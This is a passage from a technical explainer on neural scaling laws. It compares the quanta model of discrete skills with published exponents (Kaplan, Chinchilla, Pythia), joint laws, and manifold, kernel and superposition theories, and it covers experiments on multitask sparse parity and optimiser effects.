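When $\theta_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the sum falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, not quanta. After $n$ examples, the learner has probably seen the features that are much more common than one in $n$ and missed those that are much rarer. This is the same cut-off as in the quanta model, with a threshold of one example.

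Hutter also tried other frequency distributions. With $m$ equally common features, the error decays exponentially, as $e^{-n/m}$. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error is proportional to $1/n$, which is still a power law but far steeper than the ones researchers see when they train neural networks. Within this model, an observed exponent well below 1 thus suggests a long tail of rare features.

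Real text fits the formula only roughly. Hutter took word frequencies from a book, where more than half the words appeared just once, and calculated the learning curve for a task that assigns each word to a class. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well at moderate $n$. For larger $n$ the error fell faster, because a book contains a finite number of words and the learner was running out of new ones. The quanta sequence would have to be extremely long to avoid the same problem.

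Learning from a single example also makes the curve noisy. Each new prediction is either right or wrong, so when the expected error is 1%, Hutter would have to average about 10,000 runs to measure it to within a tenth of its value. Averaging over all the predictions made so far removes most of this noise, even in a single run.

A higher threshold reduces the role of chance in what the network learns. When one example is enough, a feature with an expected count of 0.5 appears in 39% of training sets. With a threshold of 100, a quantum with an expected 50 examples almost never reaches it, and one with an expected 200 almost always does. Michaud and colleagues give this lower variance as one difference between their model and Hutter's. They also include model size, which Hutter leaves out, and allow a quantum to be an algorithm that works on new inputs, whereas Hutter's learner can't generalise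 at all.

### Predicting when a skill will appear

If the quanta model is right, we could predict when a model will learn a skill from how often the skill is used. If a skill that helps on one token in 10,000 appears after a billion tokens of training, a skill that helps on one token in a million should appear after about 100 billion. This prediction depends only on the threshold assumption, not on the power law. To predict how many parameters a network needs to learn the skill, we also need the skill's rank in the quanta sequence. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a skill used 100 times less often is about 27 times further down the sequence, so it should require a network about 27 times as large.

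Michaud and colleagues raise this kind of forecast as a possibility, but the hard part is finding how often a skill would be used. Somebody would have to identify the tokens that the skill would help predict before any model had it. Counting how often a topic comes up in the training text isn't enough, because a document may mention addition without containing any token that the ability to add would help predict, while a table of prices may contain many.

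Most abilities that people care about would also require several quanta. Michaud and colleagues suggest that performance on a benchmark task improves steadily with scale if the task's quanta lie far apart in the quanta sequence, and jumps if they lie close together. If a task can't be done without all of its quanta, the ability appears only once the model has learned the rarest one, so a forecast based on their average frequency would be too early.

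Each additional quantum also improves fewer predictions than the one before. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a network that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 quanta improves its predictions on 3.1% of tokens, and adding the next 90,000 quanta improves them on 1.2%. The millionth quantum helps on about one token in 780 million, so a random sample of ten million tokens would probably contain none that it helps on.

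## Whether measured scaling laws fit, and what else would explain them

The quanta model predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters, with exponents related by $\alpha_D = \alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with published exponents that Pablo Villalobos had compiled from studies of language, images, speech and recommendations. In most of the results from one large set of experiments, by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent was smaller than the parameter exponent, as predicted. But the points were widely scattered, and some of the "data" exponents may have described training steps instead. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too messy to confirm or refute the prediction.

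### Exponents from single studies

In individual studies, measured exponents fall both above and below the quanta model's predictions. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies 0.071 for data, but the measured value was 0.095. For the Pythia language models, whose parameter exponent was 0.083, the quanta model predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. They had left the largest of the seven models out of the parameter fit because it didn't follow the trend.

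Neither comparison is a fair test, because the relation applies to the loss above the floor and these fits have no floor. *Predict before you train* (2026) includes a floor, although its best fit puts it at the lowest value allowed. Its models learn from jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The measured exponent for parameters is 0.225, from which the quanta model would predict 0.18 for data, but the measured data exponent is 0.059. The parameter exponent could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.29, but even 0.14 would imply a data exponent of 0.12, twice the measured one.

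The best-studied case is Chinchilla. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a scaling law with a floor, reporting exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent, the quanta model would predict a data exponent of 0.25. The measured 0.28 is closer to that prediction than to 0.34, the value if the two exponents were equal.

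This modest success relied on a faulty fit. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published plots and found that the reported law didn't fit them. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants had biased the law's predictions. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The corrected exponents, which Michaud quotes in his 2026 post, are about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the quanta model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, which is smaller than the parameter exponent, but the measured one is larger.

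| Models | Parameter exponent | Data exponent predicted | Data exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (no floor) | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia (no floor) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037–0.06 (training steps) |
| Particle jets | 0.225 | 0.18 | 0.059 |
| Chinchilla, first fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Unlike the original fit, the refit agrees with DeepMind's two other estimates of how to divide training compute between parameters and tokens, which is a separate reason to trust it. Those estimates suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at equal rates. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, each should then grow as the square root of compute. DeepMind's third method used the fitted law, which implies that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power $\alpha_D/(\alpha_N+\alpha_D)$.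 That power is 0.45 with the original exponents and 0.51 with the corrected ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested various changes to the method and found that the recommended split changed little.

Under the quanta model, tokens should instead grow faster than parameters, because a network with room for $n$ quanta needs an amount of text proportional to $n^{1+\alpha}$ to learn them all. At $\alpha = 0.35$, a network ten times larger should get 22 times as much text, compared with ten times as much under the Chinchilla rule. The best number of parameters would grow as compute to the power $1/(2+\alpha)$, which is 0.43 for this $\alpha$, compared with 0.50 under the Chinchilla rule.

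Small differences in exponents need some caution, because measured exponents depend on how researchers count parameters. Kaplan's study had put this last exponent at 0.73. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to leaving the embedding tables out of the parameter count and working with small models.

Defenders of the quanta model could also assume that rarer quanta take up more parameters, which lowers the parameter exponent but not the data exponent. With $\alpha = 0.59$ and each quantum's size proportional to its rank raised to the power 0.68, the model reproduces the corrected Chinchilla exponents. The thousandth quantum would need about 110 times as many parameters as the first, which is not absurd. But with this extra constant the model can match almost any pair of exponents, so the match would no longer be evidence for the model.

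### Laws for parameters and data together

The predicted exponents apply when only one resource is scarce, so a law for both has to say how the two limits combine. On the simplest reading of the quanta model, each resource sets its own maximum number of quanta and the lower maximum counts. The loss is then

$$L = E + \max\left(A\,N^{-\alpha},\; B\,D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}\right)$$

Larger networks generally learn from fewer examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reached the same loss after fewer training tokens. The quanta model wrongly predicts that adding parameters makes no difference once the data term is the larger one. The error seems to come from assuming that a quantum needs the same threshold number of examples whatever the size of the network.

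The Chinchilla law adds the two contributions instead:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha_N} + B\,D^{-\alpha_D}$$

Here more parameters always help, but they don't change how much extra data lowers the loss. Going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers it by the same amount in a tiny model as in a huge one.

A third form combines the resources before converting them into loss. It assumes that $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of quanta learned, is the sum of one term for parameters and one for data:

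$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N} + \frac{B}{D^{1/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose that the parameters alone would allow 1,000 quanta, as would the data alone, and that $\alpha = 0.4$. Under the strict bottleneck, the network learns 1,000 quanta. Under the third form, it learns 500, which makes the loss above the floor 1.32 times as high as under the strict bottleneck. If we add the two contributions instead, that loss is twice as high as under the strict bottleneck.

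Xu and colleagues tested these forms in June 2026. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million tokens of web text, which gave 20 combinations. Each model could go over its text up to 64 times. This suits the quanta model, because the threshold argument for data assumes repeated passes. In the formulas, $D$ is then the length of the text in tokens, not counting repeats.

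They chose the number of passes, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, separately for each combination. With a single pass over 100 million tokens, loss rose with model size, from 4.87 for the smallest model to 5.30 for the largest. With tuning, loss fell with model size, from 3.62 to 3.34. The laws therefore describe the best loss Xu and colleagues could get from a given model and text, not the loss a standard training run would produce.

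The benefit of extra text depended strongly on model size. In the law that Xu and colleagues found to fit best, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. An additive law such as Chinchilla's can't represent this difference. When they fitted the Chinchilla form to the smaller datasets and used it to predict the losses at 400 million tokens, the predictions were 0.060 nats too low for the smallest model and 0.014 too high for the largest.

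Their best-fitting law, called SoftQ, adds one constant $\rho$ to the quanta form:

$$L = E + \left(A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,D^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

The constant $\rho$ controls how sharply the limit switches from one resource to the other. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the quanta form, and a very large $\rho$ gives the strict bottleneck. If $\rho = \alpha$, the two contributions add, as in the Chinchilla law, but the exponents still obey the quanta relation. The fitted value was 0.80, much closer to the quanta form than to addition.

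The next table gives each law's root-mean-square error in nats. The law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues discounts repeated tokens and surplus parameters. The last column is for a separate set of models by Konwoo Kim and colleagues.

| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 results | Predicting 400 million tokens | Kim's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
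| Quanta form | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta form does better than the Chinchilla law in every column with one fewer constant, which is probably the quanta model's best result on real scaling data. The result is still weaker than it looks, because the quanta model determines the behaviour when one resource is scarce but not how the two combine. Xu and colleagues call the joint form a smooth interpolation for this reason, and the good fit may come mostly from letting the resources interact.

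The fitted constants are also unstable. The quanta form gives $\alpha = 0.14$ on Xu's results and 0.50 on Kim's, although both teams took their text from the same collection. The floor is 0.23 nats in one case and 2.32 in the other, and it drops to nearly zero when Xu and colleagues leave out the results for 400 million tokens. If $\alpha$ measured how quickly skills become rarer in the text, and the floor measured the text's irreducible loss, neither should vary so much. The data may cover too small a range to determine the constants, since they go up to only 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens.

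Interaction between the resources isn't specific to quanta either. Kaplan and colleagues already used a joint law with an outer exponent in 2020:

$$L = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Kaplan and colleagues' law is SoftQ with no floor and $\rho = 1+\alpha$ if its two exponents obey the quanta relation. They arrived at it without assuming anything about skills. *Skaling* (2026) combines this kind of coupling with Chinchilla's exponents. On one large collection of training runs, the coupled law had a lower error than the Chinchilla law when predicting larger models (0.47 versus 1.48) and larger datasets (0.88 versus 1.98). The two laws were about equally good for the most distant predictions.

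Researchers also haven't settled on one law for repeated data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) extends another formula, by Lovelace and colleagues. The resulting law fit the paper's training runs better than two other laws from the same year, and it also predicted runs with twice the compute of the largest runs used to fit it.

### Other explanations for the power law

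Several theories derive power laws without dividing what a model knows into skills. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) treats learning as approximating a smooth function. A network's inputs have many coordinates, but they may vary in only $d$ independent ways and so lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, or manifold. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters covers this surface with about $N$ patches and uses a straight-line approximation on each.

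1. The width of a patch is proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, because $N$ patches have to cover $d$ dimensions.
2. On a patch of width $s$, a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve has an error proportional to $s^2$.
3. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it is proportional to $s^4$, and therefore to $N^{-4/d}$.

The exponent is then $4/d$. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this relation on small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could set the dimension. For language, an exponent of 0.35 would imply about 11 dimensions and Kaplan's 0.076 about 53, so the estimated dimension depends heavily on whether we fit a floor.

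More training examples also cover the surface more densely, so the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$. By the same reasoning, the exponents for parameters and data should be equal. The corrected Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37 fit this prediction much better than the quanta model's, but the particle-jet values of 0.225 and 0.059 fit both poorly, and this one worse. Theories of this kind also predict that performance improves gradually and on all inputs, with no moment at which the network acquires a skill.

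Another group of theories does have a list of things to learn, in a definite order. They start from kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training inputs. Under certain conditions, very wide networks behave in the same way. The function that measures similarity breaks down into eigenmodes, which are patterns over the whole set of possible inputs, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that determines how easily the method learns it. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, worked out how the error depends on these eigenvalues. James Simon and colleagues later restated the result in *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021). Without noise or regularisation, the method learns a fraction

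$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

of mode $i$. The constant $\kappa$ falls as the number of examples grows, and its value makes all these fractions add up to that number.

As with quanta, the method learns the most important modes first, and if their contributions to the target function follow a power law, the error generally follows one too. But it learns every mode gradually. A mode whose eigenvalue is ten times $\kappa$ is 91% learned, one whose eigenvalue equals $\kappa$ is half learned, and one at a tenth of $\kappa$ is 9% learned. If eigenvalues fall as $i^{-1.5}$, the modes between 91% and 9% learned cover a 22-fold range of ranks.

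In the kernel theory, every example carries some information about every mode, so $n$ examples are enough to learn roughly $n$ modes. In the quanta model, learning $n$ quanta takes about $n^{1+\alpha}$ examples. So for the same power-law tail, the kernel theory predicts a larger data exponent, $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

Superposition provides a third explanation. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that even a small network represents nearly all the features it needs, and that its high loss comes from interference between them rather than from missing skills. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so if the loss comes mainly from this overlap, doubling the network's width halves the part of the loss above the floor. When developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters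 grows roughly as $m^3$, which gives a parameter exponent of about 1/3, very close to Chinchilla's.

Liu, Liu and Gore controlled the amount of superposition in their small artificial networks. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the quanta model. With strong superposition, the loss fell as roughly $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions. They also found signs of strong superposition in real language models. If they are right, the parameter exponent depends on geometry and is little evidence of how often skills are useful.

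These theories may be compatible. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, by Ari Brill, derives both the manifold picture and the quanta picture from percolation theory, the study of how random connections between neighbouring points join them into clusters. As connections are added, the points first form many separate clusters, and then most of them join a single one. Near the threshold between these two states, the sizes of the separate clusters follow a power law. In Brill's model, a dataset may likewise consist of many separate clusters, which a network learns one after another, like quanta, or of one dominant manifold, which the network approximates more and more closely.

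This would fill a gap in the quanta model, which assumes that use frequencies follow a power law but doesn't explain why. It would also mean that whether quanta or smooth approximation applies depends on the data, so the same architecture could behave differently on text and on particle jets. Researchers would still need to show which of the two cases describes text.

### Frequencies in board games

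Neumann and Gros (2024) applied the quanta model outside language in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. AlphaZero is a program that learns board games by playing against itself, and its playing strength also follows scaling laws. Games branch at every move, so a few early positions come up often while most later ones are rare. Neumann and Gros found that the frequencies of positions roughly follow a power law, and that AlphaZero's networks reduced their error on positions in order from most to least frequent. The common positions were not simply easier, since early positions are generally harder to evaluate than late ones.

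In some games, larger networks played worse than smaller ones. Unusually, positions from the end of these games were among the most common. The larger networks apparently got better at those positions and worse at the early ones that mattered more for winning. This supports the claim that frequency determines what a network learns first. It provides little evidence about whether skills are discrete, however, because one skill, such as recognising a threat, could help in thousands of positions, and one position may require several skills.

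### What a power law leaves open

A power law can't show whether skills are discrete, and we can see why by changing the quanta model slightly. Suppose that a network learns quantum $k$ only partly, to a fraction $f(k/n)$ that falls smoothly from 1 for very common quanta to 0 for very rare ones. Here $n$ no longer counts complete quanta but marks how far down the list the network has got. With $x = k/n$, the reducible loss is proportional to

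$$\int_0^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,\bigl[1-f(k/n)\bigr]\,dk \;=\; n^{-\alpha}\int_0^\infty x^{-(\alpha+1)}\,\bigl[1-f(x)\bigr]\,dx$$

The last integral doesn't depend on $n$, so as long as it is finite, the loss still falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. For example, if $f(x) = 1/(1+x^2)$, quantum $n/3$ is 90% learned, quantum $n$ is half learned and quantum $3n$ is 10% learned. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the reducible loss is then 7% higher than in the all-or-nothing version at every scale. Anyone fitting a curve would absorb that 7% into a constant, so they wouldn't notice the difference.

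A power law rules out some possibilities, such as a short list of equally common skills, which would make the error fall exponentially in Hutter's model. The relations between exponents can rule out more, and so far they count against the simplest version of the quanta model.

A better test would be to train models on data in which rare skills are even rarer, so that use frequencies fall more steeply with rank. The quanta model predicts that the loss would then fall faster with both parameters and data. The strong superposition theory predicts almost no change in the exponent for parameters, and the manifold theory predicts a change only if the dimension of the data changes too. Nobody knows the list of skills in ordinary text or their frequencies, so for now researchers can only run this test on data they have constructed themselves.

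## Experiments on artificial tasks with known skills

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues created an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. It consists of hundreds of small skills whose frequencies they chose, so they could check the quanta model's derivation against trained networks.

### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In multitask sparse parity, each input is a string of control bits followed by task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position identifies the subtask. The answer is the parity of a small subset of the task bits, and this subset differs from one subtask to the next. The network has to learn the subsets from examples alone.

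Here is a tiny version with three subtasks and eight task bits, which in this example are 10110010:

| Control bits | Relevant task bits | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1st, 4th, 6th | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 2nd, 3rd, 7th | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 3rd, 5th, 8th | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Parity suits the purpose because it makes each skill indivisible in function by design. A network that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance, since the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Its loss on the subtask stays at 0.693 nats until it uses all three.

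The main experiment had 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and subsets of three bits, giving 161,700 possible subsets for each subtask. The subtask frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps, on fresh batches of 20,000 examples. An average batch contained about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and only one of the rarest. To study the effect of the amount of data separately, they fixed the size of the network and trained it with multiple passes over training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

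On each subtask, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped steeply towards zero. The drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency, and the mean loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The same pattern appeared across networks of different sizes and across training sets of different sizes. Each subtask had a rough scale below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. The results for network size were noisier, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

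So ordinary training can produce a smooth scaling law out of many separate jumps, at least on data with the right structure.

### Where the predicted exponents fail

The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the quanta model predicts $0.4/1.4 \approx 0.29$, but the measured value was about 0.45.

One cause is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. The most common subtask is about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so the rarest should take 6,000 times as many steps to learn if learning time is proportional to $1/p_k$. Under the measured relation, $p_k^{-0.81}$, it would take only about 1,150 times as many. But using that relation in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap.

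The finite number of subtasks probably matters too. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, but this task has 500, so the fraction of examples whose subtask the network lacks is proportional to $n^{-0.4} - 500^{-0.4}$. When the network has learned 100 subtasks, this fraction falls as steeply as a power law with an exponent of 0.84. Hutter's learning curve for the words of a book steepened for the same reason.

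Michaud and colleagues also varied $\alpha$. Raising it makes rare skills rarer still. The parameter exponent rose with $\alpha$, as the quanta model predicts, but too quickly. It was below $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ was small and above it when $\alpha$ was large. They suspect that a network's size affects both how much the network can hold and how well training works.

The data exponent was much too high for small $\alpha$. They attributed this to recording each network's loss at its lowest point, which on limited data came before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they counted the subtasks learned at any time during training, the number grew roughly as $D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, as the threshold argument predicts.

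### A model with an exact solution

The quanta model assumes how long each skill takes to learn. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive it from the training process instead. Their model receives a ready-made function $g_k$ for each subtask, which gives the right answer as $+1$ or $-1$ on inputs from that subtask and 0 on all others. It only has to learn how strongly to use each function, and that strength is the product of two parameters:

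$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k b_k\, g_k$$

This is the two-part mechanism that we used earlier to explain abrupt learning, with one copy for each skill. If training minimises the squared error and the full strength is 1, the strength $u_k = a_k b_k$ obeys

$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = 2p_k\,u_k(1-u_k)$$

Every skill follows the same S-shaped learning curve, but the time it takes is exactly proportional to $1/p_k$, so a skill ten times rarer takes ten times longer to learn. The model therefore has the same exponents as the quanta model for parameters, data and steps. It also gives an exponent for compute, which Nam and colleagues define as parameters multiplied by steps. The best use of compute is to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model has room for. The loss then falls as compute to the power $-\alpha/(\alpha+2)$, or $-0.17$ at $\alpha = 0.4$.

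Suppose that $\alpha = 0.4$ and every skill starts at a ten-thousandth of its full strength. By the equation, when the 1,000th skill is 90% learned, the 1,400th is 10% learned. These ranks differ by a factor of 1.4, compared with about 22 in kernel regression, so learning here is much closer to all-or-nothing. Even so, the model is still partway through learning about 400 skills at once.

A real network has to learn the functions $g_k$ from scratch. Nam and colleagues allowed for this with one adjustable constant for each resource. They fitted the constants to networks that learned a single parity task, then used them to predict when networks with five subtasks would learn each one. The fits implied that a real network learns 22 times more slowly than the idealised model, needs about 800 examples per skill, and uses about four hidden neurons per skill. The predictions matched the onset of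 the five skills fairly well. In a transformer, the time at which each of five skills appeared also grew with rank as the theory predicts.

This is a small version of the forecasting that the quanta model is meant to allow. It works here because the subtasks differ only in frequency. We have no reason to expect one set of constants to fit skills as different as closing brackets and adding numbers.

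Real networks took longer to finish learning a skill than the model predicted, because several neurons contribute to each skill and grow at different rates. An apparently single drop in the loss is therefore the sum of several smaller ones. The results for network size varied widely between runs, because small networks occasionally used their neurons on a rare skill while missing a more common one. Even when skills differ only in frequency, then, networks tend to learn the more common ones first but don't always do so.

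### Gradual progress under a flat loss

The model of Nam and colleagues has the functions $g_k$ built in, so it leaves out how a network finds the relevant bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues had already studied this for a single parity task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained many kinds of network, and nearly all stayed at chance level for a long time and then improved rapidly.

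Barak and colleagues found that the gradient can favour the relevant bits from the beginning, by a small amount that training steadily amplifies. They tracked the largest change in any weight since the start, which showed gradual progress while the loss was still flat and looked different when the network trained on noise. If the network were instead searching at random for the right subset during the plateau, some runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The length of the plateau also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

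They also proved that a plateau must occur in an idealised network, which multiplies several weighted sums of the input bits. Take three sums, each covering a third of the bits, and suppose that each third contains one relevant bit. The bits have the values $+1$ and $-1$, and all weights start at 1. Under continuous training, the weights on the irrelevant bits don't change, while those on the relevant bits obey

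$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

Time runs from 0 to 1 here, and $w$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. With 300 input bits, we can calculate how often the network gives the right answer:

| Time | Weight on relevant bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.96 | 25 | 98% |

For most of training, the 99 irrelevant bits in each sum outweigh the relevant one. Accuracy depends on getting all three sums right, so it stays near 50% until the relevant weights are large. Barak and colleagues proved that for three or more relevant bits, the share of time this network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the number of input bits grows.

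These results limit what "indivisible in learning" can mean. The network's performance goes from chance to nearly perfect in a short phase, but the mechanism behind it grows from the first step of training. This is compatible with the quanta model, which only requires the loss to drop suddenly. But it is misleading to say that a network's weights either contain a quantum or don't, because a network that performs at chance on a skill may be three quarters of the way to learning it. If language models learn in the same way, a snapshot of one would contain many partly formed mechanisms that don't yet affect its predictions. Someone who could measure them could forecast a new ability before any test detected it.

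### The Domino effect

The 2023 networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected, probably because of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, a very common optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino effect.

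The cause is easiest to see in a simpler optimiser called SignGD, which is what remains of Adam if it doesn't average over past gradients. SignGD looks only at the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount. Suppose a network has four parameters, and the entries below show the directions in which each skill would improve:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
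|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common skill | 9 | −9 | 9 | −9 |
| Rare skill | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 10 | −8 | 8 | −10 |
| Step taken | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The common skill determines all four signs. For the rare skill, two of the steps help and two do equal harm, so the network makes no progress on it. Once the network has learned the common skill, the first row shrinks to zero and the rare skill determines every sign. The steps are as large as before, although the gradient is nine times smaller. The network therefore takes as long to learn the rare skill as it took to learn the common one, and finishes after twice the time. Ordinary gradient descent would adjust the weights for both skills from the start, each at a speed proportional to its own gradient.

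Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a simplified model in which each skill is a direction in the space of parameters. As they made the second skill rarer, its learning time under gradient descent grew in proportion to $1/p$. Under SignGD, it levelled off at twice the first skill's learning time, and under Adam the result was in between. This would explain why learning times in the 2023 networks, which were trained with Adam, followed $p^{-0.81}$. It also fits the fact that learning times proportional to $1/p$ worked for Nam and colleagues, who used gradient descent for that experiment.

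The effect changes the predicted exponent. Let $u_k$ be the fraction of skill $k$ that the network has yet to learn. Liu and colleagues treat the fixed step size as a resource that skills share in proportion to their gradients. If none of it goes to waste, then

$$\frac{du_k}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_k u_k}{\sum_j p_j u_j}$$

where $\eta$ depends on the step size. Adding up over all $k$, the right-hand side comes to $-\eta$, so the total amount of skill still to learn falls at a constant rate. The number of skills learned is then proportional to the number of steps $S$, and the reducible loss falls as $S^{-\alpha}$ instead of $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, this raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.40, much closer to the measured 0.45.

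The new exponent doesn't require a model to learn skills strictly one after another. That would happen only if each skill were far rarer than the one before, but in a power law the 1,000th and 1,001st skills are almost equally common. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the equation implies that the skills between 90% and 10% learned span a ninefold range of ranks, so the model would be learning a great many at once.

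Liu and colleagues then returned to multitask sparse parity and trained networks with four settings of Adam. For the settings that performed best, the step exponent generally lay between the two predictions. The parameter exponent also changed with the settings, even though the settings don't affect the list of skills or their frequencies. Scaling exponents therefore depend partly on the training method.

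With the Domino effect, the exponents for parameters and data should be the same, and the corrected Chinchilla exponents nearly are. Liu and colleagues point out the better agreement without claiming that their model fully describes real scaling. The argument concerns training steps, so it applies when models see most of their text only once. It doesn't change the threshold argument for models that go over a limited text many times.

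The simplified model gives another reason for caution. When it had to learn 1,000 skills with fewer than 1,000 parameters, the directions for different skills overlapped and interfered with each other. The quanta model predicts a parameter exponent of zero when the $k$th most common skill is used with frequency proportional to $1/k$, but the measured exponent was about 0.34. When skills overlap, the exponent depends on how they share space as well as on their frequencies, as in the superposition theory.

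### Skills that build on other skills

The subtasks described so far are independent, so learning one doesn't help with another. Compositional multitask sparse parity removes this restriction by allowing several control bits to be 1 at once. The answer is then the parity of the bits in all the corresponding subsets. If subtasks 1 and 2 each depend on three bits, their combination depends on six.

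Learning the combination directly would be very hard. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six bits out of 100, over 7,000 times as many as there are for choosing three, and Barak and colleagues found that the number of training steps rises steeply with the number of relevant bits. But a network that has already learned both subtasks only has to take the parity of their two answers.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), which Michaud co-authored, reports that networks learn such combined skills far more easily when the training data also include the simple ones. So frequency alone does not determine the order of learning. Removing all the simple subtasks from the data would make the combined one more frequent but slower to learn, whereas the quanta model predicts that it would be learned faster. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in their letter task.

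In the parity task, when a network learns part of a combined skill depends on how often that part is useful *alone*. Every example that requires the combined skill also requires its parts, so counting these examples would make the parts at least as common as the whole, and learning by frequency would put them first. But the network gets almost no help in learning one part from examples where it also lacks the rest. In ordinary text, simple skills are probably useful alone more often than the complex skills that depend on them, in which case the order by frequency would still hold approximately, though nobody has shown that this is true in general.

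### From parity to language

Experiments with parity can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that language models use it. The designers built discreteness into the task. Control bits indicate which skill each input requires, whereas a language model has to infer this from context. The subtasks are equally difficult, and each input involves only one. Most importantly, partial knowledge of a parity is useless. Partial knowledge of a skill like addition already helps, so a task made up of such skills would probably show more gradual learning on each one.

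We may learn more about language from the failures than from the successes. In multitask sparse parity, the skills are discrete and their frequencies follow a power law by construction, yet the quanta model still gets the step exponent wrong. The measured value of 0.45 was above even the 0.4 predicted for parameters, and the corrected Chinchilla exponents deviate in the same direction. Because this kind of mismatch occurs even when the skills are known to be discrete, the Chinchilla mismatch is only weak evidence against discrete skills in language models. A good match would likewise be only weak evidence for them.

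Artificial tasks can also be used to test methods for finding skills inside a network, because the researchers already know which skills the task requires. Michaud and colleagues tested their gradient clustering on a parity network and found that it distorted the frequencies of the subtasks even there.

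## How the loss on single tokens falls

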